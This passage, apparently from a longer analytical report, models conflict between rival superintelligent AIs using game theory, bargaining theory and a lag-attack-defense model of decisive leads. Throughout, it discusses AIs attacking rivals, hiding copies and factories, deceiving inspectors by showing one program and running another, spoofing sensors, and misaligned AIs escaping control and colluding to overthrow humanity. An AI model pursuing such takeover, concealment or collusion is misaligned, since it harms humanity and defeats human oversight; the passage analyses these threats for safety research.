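Even where defenses are weak, an AI may decide not to attack because a rival might notice and hit back. In TaoSecurity's *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009), the computer security specialist Richard Bejtlich reversed the familiar argument that attackers need to succeed only once. An intruder inside a network has to hide every trace of its presence, because the defender needs to find only one. The intruder is more likely to be noticed as it spreads to more machines. This problem is also called the attacker's dilemma.

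The reasoning is easy to put into numbers. Let *d* be the chance that rivals detect an attack in time to punish it, *G* what the attacker gains if they don't, and *P* what it loses if they do. The attack pays when

(1 − *d*) × *G* > *d* × *P*

and the threat of punishment deters it when *d* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *P*). Suppose the gain is 100. A punishment of 50 deters the attack once the chance of detection reaches 100/150, or 67%. A punishment of 400 deters it once the chance reaches 100/500, or 20%.

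An AI can't lose more than it has, so the more it holds, the more its rivals can punish it. An AI with a third of the world's resources could gain the other two-thirds but lose only its own third, so deterring it takes a 67% chance of detection. An AI with 80% could gain 20% and lose 80%, so a 20% chance is enough. In general, the required chance of detection equals the share of resources that the attacker doesn't yet have. This supports Buterin's idea that a powerful AI would be reluctant to risk a partial failure. It also suggests that weak, desperate AIs are the hardest to deter, although they are less likely to have a weapon that works. The calculation assumes that an AI values each extra unit of resources equally and that its rivals could take everything it has.

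Plans with more steps are more likely to be detected. If each step has a 95% chance of going unnoticed, a five-step plan has a 77% chance of staying hidden throughout. The 23% chance of detection is enough to deter an AI that faces a punishment of 400. A punishment of 50 would deter it only if the plan had at least 22 steps.

But this treats the steps as independent, and they might not be. An AI that finds a way to feed false data to its rivals' sensors could hide every later step at once. Rivals may also have little to look at. Bejtlich pointed out that a security team's chance of detecting an intruder depends on how much it can see, which it often can't control because other departments own the computers. AIs watching each other are in a worse position, because a hacker leaves traces in the defender's network, while an AI that develops a weapon in its own factory may leave none where its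 rivals can look.

In TaoSecurity's *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), Bejtlich argued that intruders generally can't hide perfectly forever. Those who stay briefly and steal little are harder to catch, but he thought both limits were good for the defense. That is reasonable when the danger is theft, but less reassuring if a superintelligence needs only a few seconds inside a rival's systems to switch off the rival's defenses.

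#### When punishment comes too late

If a new weapon destroys all of a rival's forces at once, the rival can't punish the attacker, even if it knows who did it. So *d* must be the chance of detecting a plan in time to respond. Suppose that rivals notice 90% of plans, but half of those only after the weapon has worked. Then *d* is 45%, which is too low to deter an AI facing a punishment of 50.

Hiding, as in Herd's scenario, also weakens the threat of retaliation. An AI with secret copies and factories might lose only 10 instead of 50 when its rivals strike back, so the chance of detection would have to reach 91% to deter it. States under nuclear threat can't hide their cities this way.

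Rivals also can't solve the problem by treating every suspicious sign as an attack. If a monitoring system raised a false alarm in one month out of a hundred, and they retaliated each time, they would start a needless war in about one year out of nine. They could wait for stronger evidence or use milder punishments, but waiting would give a real attacker more time, and milder punishments would give it less to fear. The same trade-off applies to threats to sabotage a rival's AI project before it pulls ahead.

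### Coalitions against the strongest

The argument so far has mostly considered one attacker and one defender, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) criticizes measuring the offense-defense balance this way. When power is spread among many AIs and the people who run them, their vulnerability depends on all of their abilities and on the institutions that connect them. An AI that could beat any single rival might therefore still lose to all of them together.

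Suppose four AIs hold 40, 20, 20 and 20 units of resources. The largest could defeat any one of the others, but the three together have 60 units to its 40. They have good reason to unite, because if the largest conquers one of them and takes its resources, it will have 60 units and the remaining two will have 40 between them. *Resilience via fragmented power* extends this reasoning, arguing that a misaligned AI becomes a problem only when it can exercise substantial power. On this view, society should worry less about stopping every misaligned AI from existing than about preventing any one from accumulating too much power.

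The weakness is that each ally may wait for another to act. In the example, suppose the largest AI has attacked one of the others and the remaining two are deciding whether to help. If neither helps, the attacker wins and will attack them next. If one helps, the sides are equal at 40 units each, and the attacker wins half the time. If both help, assume the attack always fails.

A bystander that knows the other will help can raise its own chance of survival from 50% to 100% by joining in, which is worth 10 of its 20 units. It joins if fighting uses up 5 units, but if fighting uses up 12, it does better to stay out and let the other take the losses. Yet it would fight if it knew that the other wouldn't, since even odds of keeping 8 units are better than certain defeat. So each has a reason to wait. Political scientists call this buck-passing, and a common example is the failure of Britain,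 France and the Soviet Union to act together against Germany in the late 1930s. Adding more bystanders can make the problem worse, because each one matters less to the result.

Waiting would be especially dangerous against a superintelligence that could finish its attack in days or hours. The AIs might do better than governments did, because they could assess the danger faster and agree on a plan in advance. But they would have to keep to the plan even if fighting caused heavy losses, and a weaker AI might prefer to join the attacker in return for a share of the gains.

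Even a loyal coalition can't help if the strongest AI is stronger than all the others combined. With 70 units against their 30, it might win even if they unite. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that accelerating AI progress could open a similar gap between states, one that would be practically impossible to close while the growth continues. One proposed remedy is "balance of power guarantees", assurances that AI development won't significantly change the balance among the major states. Special hardware in AI chips might help states check that others are keeping to them. The guarantees would have to take effect while the weaker states could still threaten the leader, because afterward the leader would have little reason to accept them.

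## The case that rival AIs make a deal instead of fighting

The AIs might also work out how a war would probably end and divide everything accordingly instead of fighting. War destroys things that both sides want, so a deal leaves more to share, and both sides can end up with more than fighting would have given them on average. If this is right, the lead and the offense-defense balance still matter, but they mainly decide how large each AI's share is, not whether it survives.

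### Why war leaves room for a deal

The standard form of this argument comes from the political scientist James Fearon. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he pointed out that it is easy to list reasons why a state might expect to gain from a war, but harder to explain why two states that both know war is destructive don't find a settlement that spares them the losses.

Suppose two players can split $100 if they agree on how. If they don't agree, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each player on average, so neither should accept less than $30. But any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 leaves both better off than fighting.

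More generally, let *p* be the chance that side A wins, and let *c*A and *c*B be what the war would cost each side, as fractions of the prize. War is worth *p* − *c*A to A and 1 − *p* − *c*B to B. Both do better with a deal whenever A's share lies between

*p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B

The distance between these limits is *c*A + *c*B, so there is room for a deal whenever war costs anything.

The two sides don't have to be equally strong to make a deal. If A has a 90% chance of winning and war would cost each side 5% of the prize, both would prefer a deal that gives A between 85% and 95% and B the rest. A longer lead or a better weapon shifts this range in A's favor but doesn't eliminate it. But the weaker side's share can become tiny. If A is 99% certain to win and war would cost it only 1% of the prize, B can hope for 2% at most. That might satisfy an AI that only wants to keep running, but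 not one that wants as much of the universe as it can get.

The argument makes three assumptions. Both sides must recognize that there is one true chance of winning, even if they disagree about what it is. Neither side can like gambling, so each must value a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. The prize must also be divisible.

Bostrom's resource-hungry AI meets the second condition, because it values a guaranteed half of the resources and a coin flip for all of them equally. In his argument, it preferred the gamble only because it expected 10% of the resources if it kept the peace. A rival could remove its reason to fight by offering it half.

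### What a first-strike advantage does

The argument so far assumes that the odds of winning are the same whoever starts the war. Fearon compares rivals who gain an advantage by attacking first to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot.

To put this into the model, let *p*f be A's chance of winning if it strikes first and *p*s its chance if B does. A will leave a deal alone only if its share *x* is at least *p*f − *c*A. If B strikes first, B wins with chance 1 − *p*s, so B will leave the deal alone only if its own share, 1 − *x*, is at least 1 − *p*s − *c*B. This is the same as saying that *x* can be no more than *p*s + *c*B. Some share meets both conditions only if

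*p*f − *p*s ≤ *c*A + *c*B

In words, a side's chance of winning if it strikes first, minus its chance if it is struck first, cannot be larger than the two sides' combined costs of war.

Suppose that either AI has a 70% chance of winning if it strikes first and a 30% chance if its rival does, so striking first raises its chance by 40 percentage points. If war would cause each side losses worth 10% of the prize, their combined losses of 20% are smaller than that advantage, and no deal is stable. Each AI could expect 70% − 10% = 60% of the prize by attacking, and no split gives both sides 60%. If war would cause each side losses worth 25% of the prize, each could expect only 45% by attacking, and any split from 45/55 to 55/45 would hold.

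Wars that do little damage are therefore harder to avoid than destructive ones. If an AI could switch its rival off in seconds and take over its data centers intact, the war would destroy almost nothing, and even a slight first-strike advantage would rule out a stable deal. An AI that expected war to ruin the planet would have more reason to settle.

When the condition fails, both AIs still prefer some splits to war, because only one of them can strike first and get 60% by fighting. The only obstacle is that neither can stop the other from signing the deal and attacking anyway.

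The claim that AI favors attackers can mean several things, but only a higher chance of winning for the side that strikes first creates the gunslingers' problem. According to Fearon, a technology that only makes attacking less costly than defending shrinks the range of stable deals but does not create that problem. Weapons that make total victory or total defeat more likely than a stalemate, which he also considered, could make peace easier to keep, because a side that cares most about surviving would have more to fear from a war. They would not have this effect on an AI that cared only about its average share of resources.

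He doubted that first-strike advantages had often ruled out every deal. Europe's leaders in 1914 apparently held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, yet they had stayed at peace with the same weapons until that July. He thought such advantages more plausibly make other causes of war worse, by leaving fewer deals that both sides would accept. The 1914 example is less reassuring about AIs, because they might have to decide whether to fight when a new weapon is only days old.

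### Deals that the stronger side will break later

A deal also has to survive changes in the balance of power. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war even if both sides know everything about each other. The rising side would like to keep the peace by promising not to exploit its future strength, but both sides know that the promise will be worthless once that side dominates (*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Political Violence at a Glance).

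Suppose two patient AIs could fight a war that would permanently destroy a fifth of everything. The rising AI has a 30% chance of winning now and will have a 70% chance next year. If its rival attacks now, the rival can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the original total. If the rival waits, the rising AI will be able to expect 56% from a war and will demand at least that much, leaving the rival at most 44%. So the rival attacks now, although both would do better with a permanent 65/35 split in the rival's favor. The rising AI could offer the rival everything for the first year, but that would not make up for the rival's smaller share in all the later years.

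For very patient AIs, Powell's rule is that war follows when

Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*

where Δ is the rise in the chance of winning and *d* is the fraction that war destroys. With *d* at 0.2, the deal breaks once the chance rises by more than 25 percentage points. A rise from 30% to 50% would leave the rival with 60% if it waited, which beats the 56% from attacking. If the same total shift took longer, the rising AI would have more years in which to pay compensation. That would help with governments that care mainly about the next few decades, but much less with an AI that planned over millions of years.

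Fearon pointed out that the declining side may fight even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the terms it will have to accept later.

An AI that is about to improve itself is a rising side, so its rivals have reason to attack before it finishes, whatever it offers them. A leader that expects a rival to catch up within a month is a declining side, and it has the same reason to attack while it is still ahead.

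Powell showed that a first-strike advantage works in a similar way. An AI that decides to negotiate passes the chance to strike first to its rival, so negotiating itself shifts the balance of power.

He also pointed out that most models of war leave out the resources each side uses to stay armed. If two equal AIs have 50 units of resources each and must each spend 20 on deterring the other, each has 30 left to use. A war would destroy 20 of the 100 units, but the winner could disarm and use the remaining 80, so each side's average outcome from war is 40. Both would prefer war to an armed peace, even though they would have 50 each if both disarmed. This kind of war is more likely where defense takes a lot of resources.

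### Promises written in code

Most of these failures come from promises that nobody can enforce. AIs might be better than governments at making binding promises, because they are software. One AI could in principle read another's code, and either could rewrite itself so that it had to keep an agreement.

Rival AIs could keep a deal without an outside enforcer if each handed its decision to a program that can read the other side's program before acting. Both could use the same program, which waits if the other program is identical to it and strikes otherwise. In the game based on Herd's scenario, two AIs that both waited got 50 each, and two that both struck averaged 40. If one AI swaps in a different program, its rival's program strikes, and the most the first AI can average is 40. Neither AI gains by cheating, so both wait.

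Checking for identical text is too strict to be practical, since one changed character would start a war. A useful check would have to accept any program that can be shown to keep the peace. Showing this would be hard for today's AI systems, which are neural networks made of billions of numbers that training sets. Researchers can't yet tell from those numbers how a system will behave in every situation.

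#### Building a joint successor

*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) discusses a more complete solution, in which two AIs build a third whose goal combines theirs and give it everything they own. The stronger AI could insist on more weight for its goal, so the balance of power would still affect the outcome. But afterward neither original AI would have the resources to attack or to become strong enough to break the deal, and the successor wouldn't have to use resources to deter them.

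Two AIs that agreed to merge would become one decision-maker without a war. If every powerful AI joined, the result would be a singleton. So predicting that AIs will make peace doesn't necessarily mean predicting that several of them will remain.

Dai focused mainly on why a simple merger can fail. Suppose one AI wants the universe turned into paperclips and another wants staples. Each scores 1 if its item makes up at least 60% of the universe they can reach, and 0 otherwise. If they split the universe evenly, both score 0. If they build a successor that tries to maximize the sum of their scores, it will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if only slightly, and ignore the other. The AI with the neglected goal would expect this and refuse to merge.

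Both AIs might accept an even chance of getting their way. But under standard decision theory, an AI never prefers a coin flip between two outcomes to the better of the two, so the successor would have no reason to flip the coin. He concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only into an AI that is irrational under that theory. For example, its code could force it to flip a coin once, adopt the winning goal and keep it.

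Powell recommends the same remedy for human disputes over things that can't be divided. The two sides could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and save what the war would have destroyed. Fearon mentions Mafia bosses who allocated construction contracts by lottery. But a state that loses the lottery may fight anyway. If a joint successor held the lottery, the losing AI would already have given up its weapons.

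Different beliefs can also prevent a merger. In Dai's second example, two AIs find a locked safe. Each values the contents at 3, and trying a combination means giving up something they value at 2. Each is 90% sure of a different combination. Alone, each would try its own, because the expected value is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, for an expected value of only 1.35, so it would try neither. Two AIs that disagree about who would win a war might similarly struggle to agree on how much weight to give each one's goal. They might be able to solve this by agreeing to shift the weights later toward whichever AI's predictions turn out to be right.

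#### Who would be able to join

With more than two AIs, a merger can solve the problem of allies who each wait for someone else to fight, because a merged AI has nobody to wait for. But a merger also changes the balance of power suddenly. If an AI with 40 units learns that two rivals with 30 each are about to combine, it has reason to attack before they finish.

Other AIs may not want to merge with an AI that humans can still shut down or retrain, since they would have to accept human control over the successor. Misaligned AIs that had escaped human control might find it easier to merge with each other. In a comment on Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin, Finnveden wrote that several such AIs would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils.

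### Ways a deal can still fail

An AI could show its rival one program and run another in some of its data centers. It might also hide a copy of itself and a few factories, hand everything else to the successor and attack later. Each side would therefore need to check the other's hardware as well as its code, and be confident that it had found all the hardware.

Inspection could also shift the balance of power before either side has signed anything, because an AI that opens its code to a rival reveals its weaknesses. States face a similar problem when they bargain over places that are sources of military power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967. Powell, building on Fearon's work, found that such bargaining does not have to end in war if each concession changes the odds of winning only slightly, but that a large enough change can start one. Two AIs might therefore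 take turns revealing small parts of their code, though this won't work if a single flaw is enough to bring down the whole system.

#### Secrets that lose their value when shared

The two sides may also disagree about who would win. In the $100 example, if each player is certain of victory, each expects $100 − $20 = $80 from fighting, and no split can satisfy both. Fearon argued that fully rational rivals with the same information should reach the same estimate, so their disagreement must come from something only one side knows. They can't settle it simply by telling each other, because each has an incentive to exaggerate its strength to get better terms.

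Sometimes a side can't prove its strength without giving up its advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Russian leaders underestimated Japan's forces. The Japanese government was willing to compromise, but Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its army's strength, and explaining the war plan might have ruined it. An AI that had found a flaw in its rival's software would be in the same position, because the rival would fix the flaw as soon as it heard about it.

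Rival AIs might be able to compare their strength without revealing their secrets to each other by jointly building a sealed program. It would read both sides' secrets, report only the odds of victory and then erase itself. This would be much better than diplomacy, but both sides would still have to trust the computer running the program.

Even perfect information would not always prevent a war. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which became more willing to fight as it learned what Hitler wanted. If two AIs could read each other's code, one might discover that the other is patient, growing fast and certain to break the deal. Besides being honest, they would need a way to make their promises binding.

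#### Commitment races

The ability to make binding promises is also dangerous, because an AI can use it to bind itself to a threat. Kokotajlo (2019) called the result a commitment race. It resembles a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other must then swerve or crash. If both do this at the same moment, they crash.

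An AI that chooses actions purely for their expected consequences will give in to a threat if it is sure the threat is real and resisting would be worse than giving in. It will also make such threats whenever it expects to gain from them. So each AI wants to commit itself before it learns what the other has committed to, and this pushes both to make permanent decisions while they still know little.

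*The Commitment Races problem* gives an example of two AIs that never intended to bully anyone. Each modifies itself to punish bullies severely, but they define bullying using different standard mathematical rules for dividing gains. One considers any demand above the Nash bargaining solution unfair, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, these commitments lock them into all-out war.

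The two rules can give substantially different splits. Suppose there are 100 units to divide, a war would leave both sides with nothing, and the first AI has no use for more than 60. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two gains, which gives each AI 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each AI the same fraction of the most it could gain, which is 37.5 for the first and 62.5 for the second. If the first AI is committed to fighting unless it gets 50, and the second unless it gets 62.5, they go to war and both get nothing.

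One objection is that a superintelligence would be too clever to make such a mistake. Kokotajlo hoped so but didn't want to count on it, because the pressure to commit early applies before an AI has had time to think the problem through. Another is that serious threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He replied that an AI, unlike a person, could make a threat irrevocable by changing its own code. He also thought that a reputation for giving in might matter less to an AI that doesn't expect to meet many other powerful agents. He wasn't certain that commitment races would be a big problem, though by September 2020 he considered them one of the most important things to think about.

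A less rigid commitment would reduce the damage. An AI that thinks 50 is fair could accept an offer of 37.5 slightly less than 80% of the time and fight otherwise. A rival that demands 62.5 would average a little under 0.8 × 62.5 = 50, so it would gain nothing by bullying. Two AIs that honestly disagreed about fairness would go to war about one time in five instead of every time. But an AI would have to think of this policy before committing itself to a harsher one.

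## How long a lead must be to be decisive

If rival AIs can't make a deal, the leader has the first chance to act. It wins if it can attack before its rival finishes preparing defenses, so the lead it needs depends on how long attacks and defenses take. *The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, introduced the lag-attack-defense model to make this idea precise.

They circulated the paper as a draft for comments, and it doesn't seem to have been published in a journal since. Kirk-Giannini's publication list on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, did not include it as of June 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *Simon Goldstein* page lists it without a journal, though the page marks another of his papers as published.

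### The basic model

The model uses four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time (*T*) runs from an AI's creation until it is acting on its own and able to attack or defend.
- Lag time (*L*) runs from the start of the leader's takeoff to the start of the rival's.
- Attack time (*A*) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defense time (*D*) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and put in place a defense.

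An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defense ready, so it doesn't have to involve weapons. A defense gives no protection until it is finished, after which it always works.

Counting from the start of its own takeoff, the leader can strike at time *T* + *A*. The rival's defenses are ready at *L* + *T* + *D*. The leader therefore wins if

*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*

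Takeoff time is on both sides and cancels, which leaves

*A* < *L* + *D*

A lead *L* is decisive if it is longer than the attack time *A* minus the defense time *D*, or *L* > *A* − *D*. If an attack takes 100 days to prepare and a defense takes 60, the lead must be more than 40 days. If the defense takes 120 days, any lead is enough.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that a head start favors the attacker. A rival that builds defenses as fast as the leader prepares its attack will still lose, because it started later.

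Takeoff time cancels out only because it is the same for both AIs in the model. If the rival is an aligned AI, and aligning it makes its takeoff 30 days longer, the leader benefits exactly as much as it would from 30 more days of lag. Researchers call this kind of handicap an alignment tax.

The basic model also assumes that there are only two AIs, that both know which one is ahead, and that they meet in a single contest. The leader always attacks, the rival always defends, neither knows what the other has chosen, and they can't bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this last assumption with two obstacles to bargaining that Fearon identified, that each side has secrets and that nobody can enforce promises. They add that any concession by the rival would make a later attack more tempting. They accept that a leader with a lot to gain from trade might keep an agreement, but they don't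 consider AIs that could prove their intentions by showing each other their code.

### Turning guesses into probabilities

Nobody knows the three remaining times, but someone might still have a view about which is longest. There are six possible orderings, and in four of them the leader is certain to win. The last column gives Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example of how a person might spread their confidence:

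| Longest to shortest | Does the leader win? | Example probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defense | Yes | 70% |
| Lag, defense, attack | Yes | 20% |
| Defense, attack, lag | Yes | 1% |
| Defense, lag, attack | Yes | 1% |
| Attack, lag, defense | Perhaps | 4% |
| Attack, defense, lag | Perhaps | 4% |

In the first four rows, the lag or the defense time alone is longer than the attack time, so their sum is too. In the last two rows, the attack takes longer than either, but their sum could still exceed the attack time. For example, if an attack takes 10 days, the leader wins when the lag is 6 days and the defense time is 5, a total of 11, but the rival survives when they are 5 and 3, a total of 8.

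The person in the example expects the lag to last months, attacks and defenses to take days, and a defense to take about half as long as an attack. The four certain rows add up to 92%, so the chance that the leader becomes the single winner is at least 92%, even though defending is twice as fast as attacking. But 90 of those 92 points come from the two rows with the longest lag, so the result mostly restates the assumption that rivals will be months apart while attacks take days.

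Replacing the orderings with estimates of the times themselves gives a more exact answer. In a second example, the lag averages 15 days, the attack time 30 and the defense time 3, with standard deviations (typical distances from the average) of 3, 3 and 1. All three follow a normal, or bell-shaped, distribution and vary independently. (The paper doesn't name a unit, but days fit its other examples.) The leader wins if *L* + *D* − *A* is above zero. On average it is

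15 + 3 − 30 = −12

and its standard deviation is

√(3² + 3² + 1²) = √19 ≈ 4.36

The leader wins only if the total lands at least 12/4.36 = 2.75 standard deviations above its average. This happens about 0.3% of the time, matching the paper's figure of 0.003.

The result changes quickly as the lead grows. If everything else stays the same, the leader's chances are:

| Average lag (days) | Chance that the leader wins |
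|---|---|
| 15 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 25 | 32% |
| 27 | 50% |
| 30 | 75% |
| 35 | 97% |

In this example, a lead of less than three weeks is nearly useless and a lead of five weeks nearly guarantees victory. The change is this abrupt only because the example assumes everyone can predict the times accurately. If each standard deviation were half the average instead, a 15-day lead would win about 24% of the time. That much uncertainty seems more realistic, given how little anyone knows about a superintelligence's attacks.

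### What changes the lead required

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a provisional case that defense takes longer than attack, and that the lag may also be longer than the attack time. They base the first claim on cybersecurity. If a program has 100 flaws and each side has time to find one, the defender has only a 1% chance of finding the same flaw as the attacker, so the attack almost always works. Defenders do better once they can find and fix nearly every flaw. If human engineers had already fixed most of an AI's weaknesses before its takeoff, its defense time would also be shorter, and the leader would need a longer lead.

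The lag between the leading project and the next is shorter, other things equal, when more projects are trying to build powerful AI. It could be longer if abilities jump suddenly and unpredictably, because the second project might wait a long time for the same breakthrough.

Limiting the AIs' access to resources can also help the rival. In one of the paper's examples, an attack takes 100 days, a defense takes 50, and the rival is 51 days behind. The leader wins by a day, because the rival's defense would not be ready until day 101. If scarce resources make both attack and defense take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the rival's defense is ready on day 126, so the rival survives. But slowing both sides helps the rival only when attacks take longer than defenses. If a defense takes 100 days and an attack 50, making both take 50% longer widens the leader's margin.

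#### Why the speed of growth might matter after all

Because takeoff time cancels out, the model implies that it makes no difference whether progress is steady or accelerating, though Bostrom thought this mattered a great deal. The model differs because it assumes that a finished defense always works, however much more capable the attacker is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that if greater ability raises the chance of victory, the shape of the takeoff does matter.

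Economists who study conflict often use formulas of this kind, called contest success functions. One version, which the paper mentions, gives the leader a chance of

*C*₁^*m* / (*C*₁^*m* + *C*₂^*m*)

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the amounts of computing power that the leader and the rival spend on the fight, and *m* sets how much an advantage counts. Let *m* be 2, and use each AI's overall ability in place of its computing power. If both AIs double in ability every six months and the leader is one month ahead, it is always 12% more capable, so its chance of winning stays at 56%.

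Buterin made the same point in his 80,000 Hours interview, that exponential growth preserves the ratio between rivals while faster-than-exponential growth widens it. In the earlier example of accelerating growth, a one-month lead grew from a 9% advantage to an elevenfold one. Under this formula, that would raise the leader's chance of winning from 54% to 99%.

Buterin considered a sudden leap the worst case. If one AI found a way to get 100 times as much from its computers, it could use the gain to find every other improvement before its rivals did.

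### When an attack is worth the risk

So far the leader has attacked automatically. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein next suppose that it weighs what it could gain and lose. If *p* is its estimate of the chance of success, it attacks when

*p* × (value of victory) + (1 − *p*) × (value of a failed attack) > value of peace

If victory is worth 100 to the leader, peace 60 and a failed attack 0, attacking has a higher expected value than peace only if the chance of success is above 60%.

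This threshold depends on the values the leader assigns to victory, peace and a failed attack. If a failed attack would leave the leader no worse off than peace, any chance of success is enough. Peace is worth less to a leader that expects its rival to overtake it. If there is a 30% chance that the rival will eventually destroy it, peace is worth only 42, and attacking is worthwhile above a 42% chance of success. But an AI that cared mainly about the near future would gain less by removing its rival. If victory were worth only 70, the leader would need an 86% chance of winning.

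The rival nearly always does best to defend. Suppose it sees a 50% chance of being attacked and only a 10% chance of finishing its defenses in time. Defending raises its chance of survival from 50% to 55%. If survival is worth 60 units to it, the defenses are worth building as long as they use up less than 3 units.

Making the leader less confident, for instance by hiding each AI's abilities from the other, can prevent an attack. Fearon warns that secrets stop rivals from agreeing on terms, but this doesn't apply here because the AIs in the model can't make deals. If AIs can bargain, hiding information could make war either more or less likely.

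#### What retaliation adds

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider possible retaliation only against an attacker that fails, but a rival with a secure second strike could also hurt one that succeeds. If retaliation lowers the value of victory from 100 to 80, the leader needs a 75% chance of success. If it lowers the value to 60, the same as peace, even a leader certain to win would gain nothing by attacking, however long its lead.

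To profit from an attack, the leader would have to find and disable the rival's retaliatory forces as well as beat its defenses. This may take far longer than preparing an ordinary attack, so the lead has to be longer too. The threat of retaliation is a weaker deterrent if the leader fears what will happen in peacetime. If the leader values peace at only 42, victory at 60 and a failed attack at 0, attacking is still attractive when it is more than 70% sure of success.

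### When either side can attack

The rival might also choose to strike instead of defending. It starts later, so it can't attack until *L* + *T* + *A*, while the leader can have its defenses ready by *T* + *D*. It can overcome a leader that defends itself only if

*L* + *A* < *D*

The lag now counts against the attacker. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and the lag is 15, the possibilities are:

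| Defense time | Who can defeat an opponent that defends itself? |
|---|---|
| Under 15 days | Neither AI |
| 15 to 45 days | Only the leader |
| Over 45 days | Either AI, but the leader can strike 15 days earlier |

Even in the last row, attacking is dangerous for the rival. In the model, an AI that prepares an attack isn't preparing a defense, so if the leader attacks too, it destroys the rival first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect the rival to defend.

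They expect the leader to attack, because they think a failed attack is about as good for the leader as a successful defense. In both cases the two AIs survive as long-term enemies. This is doubtful, because a failed attack could bring retaliation or cut the leader off from trade, both of which the paper mentions, and a leader that defends risks neither. With the values above, a leader with a 50% chance of success would average 50 by attacking, and would do better by defending if that kept the peace.

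#### Not knowing who is ahead

Real AIs might not know which of them is ahead. Suppose two AIs know that they are six months apart, but each thinks it equally likely that it is the leader. An attack takes seven months to prepare and a defense takes four. An AI that knew it was ahead would attack, because its attack would be ready in seven months, while its rival, six months behind, would not have its defenses ready for ten. The leader's payoff would be 100 instead of 60.

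If it doesn't know, it has to average over both positions. Its average results are:

| | Rival defends | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **This AI defends** | 60 | 30 |
| **This AI attacks** | 50 | 50 |

Attacking has a payoff of 100 if the AI is ahead and 0 if it is behind, whatever its rival does. Defending always works against a rival that also defends, but against a rival that attacks, it works only if the AI is ahead. So each AI does best to defend if it thinks the chance of being attacked is less than one in three. An AI that knew it was ahead would attack, so uncertainty about which AI is ahead makes peace possible.

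But if each AI expects the other to attack, both do better to attack. And an AI that becomes more than 60% sure it is ahead will attack even a rival it expects to defend. Public test scores may therefore make an attack more likely by showing who leads, while unreleased models add uncertainty about who leads.

#### More than two AIs

Having more AIs also favors defense. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a completed defense protects an AI against every attacker, but an attacker has to defeat each rival separately to become the only one left. If it has an independent 90% chance of beating each rival, its chance of beating all of them is 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% with four rivals and 59% with five. If victory is worth 100 and peace 60, attacking four rivals is better than peace, but attacking five isn't.

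The attacker also has to divide its effort. If preparing an attack on one rival takes four months, preparing four separate attacks with the same resources will take 16, and more of its rivals will finish their defenses. Each AI meanwhile has more potential attackers. If it has no idea where it ranks among five AIs, it has only a 20% chance of being the leader. These factors all raise the value of defending.

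These advantages depend on the rivals having different weaknesses. If all five AIs run similar software, one attack might work on every rival at once. The attacker's chance of success would then stay near 90%, and each extra target wouldn't add to the time it needs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein favor a greater variety of AIs for this reason, though they note that variety might make it harder to align them all by the same method. They have similar doubts about increasing the number of projects, because this would make it harder for humans to agree not to build such AIs at all.

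An attacker might also settle for less than total victory. Destroying two of five rivals and taking their resources could leave it strong enough to defeat the others later. The paper mentions partial victories but doesn't work out when they would be worth the risk.

### Whether a six-month lead is too long

The model helps explain a disagreement between Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson about AI 2027. Kokotajlo thought that if aligned AIs were six months behind a misaligned superintelligence, they would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, even while AIs were rapidly improving themselves. Davidson replied that a takeover would require years of building physical infrastructure, so a six-month lag seemed fine. He also thought this made it less important for every company to solve alignment, and was a reason not to merge all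 the projects into one.

In the model's terms, Davidson is arguing that the attack time is long. But what matters is the difference between the attack time and the defense time, and defenders also have to build things. Buterin's sensors and air filters, for example, would have to go into millions of buildings. Suppose that an attack takes 24 months in each of these cases:

| Defense time | Lead needed to win | Is six months enough? |
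|---|---|---|
| 12 months | More than 12 months | No |
| 20 months | More than 4 months | Yes |
| 30 months | Any lead | Yes |

Davidson's conclusion therefore holds only if the defenders can finish at least six months sooner than the attacker. That is plausible if they only have to protect a few data centers and the attacker has to build an army, but less plausible if they have to protect every city against a new disease.

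Kokotajlo's worry doesn't depend on fast construction, though. He imagines the leading companies absorbing or crushing their competitors in 2028. If this left the competitors permanently powerless, it would count as an attack under Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's definition, and it would require lawyers and better products instead of factories. The relevant attack time might then be a few months, even if the robots took years to build.

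Alignment taxes widen the gap. Kokotajlo expected that aligning an AI would set a company back by more than three months, so a careful company that started level with its competitors would fall at least that far behind. He was more hopeful about a gap of three months, but he thought it unlikely that any company that close to the leader would have an aligned AI.

How decisive a lead is also depends on how fast factories can multiply. If robot factories double in number every year, a six-month lead gives the leader 41% more of them, which a rival could plausibly withstand. If they double every month, the same lead gives it 64 times as many. The years of construction that Davidson describes suggest the slower rate, at least at first, but an AI could increase the advantage from a six-month lead by designing factories that multiply much faster.

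### How far apart the leading developers are

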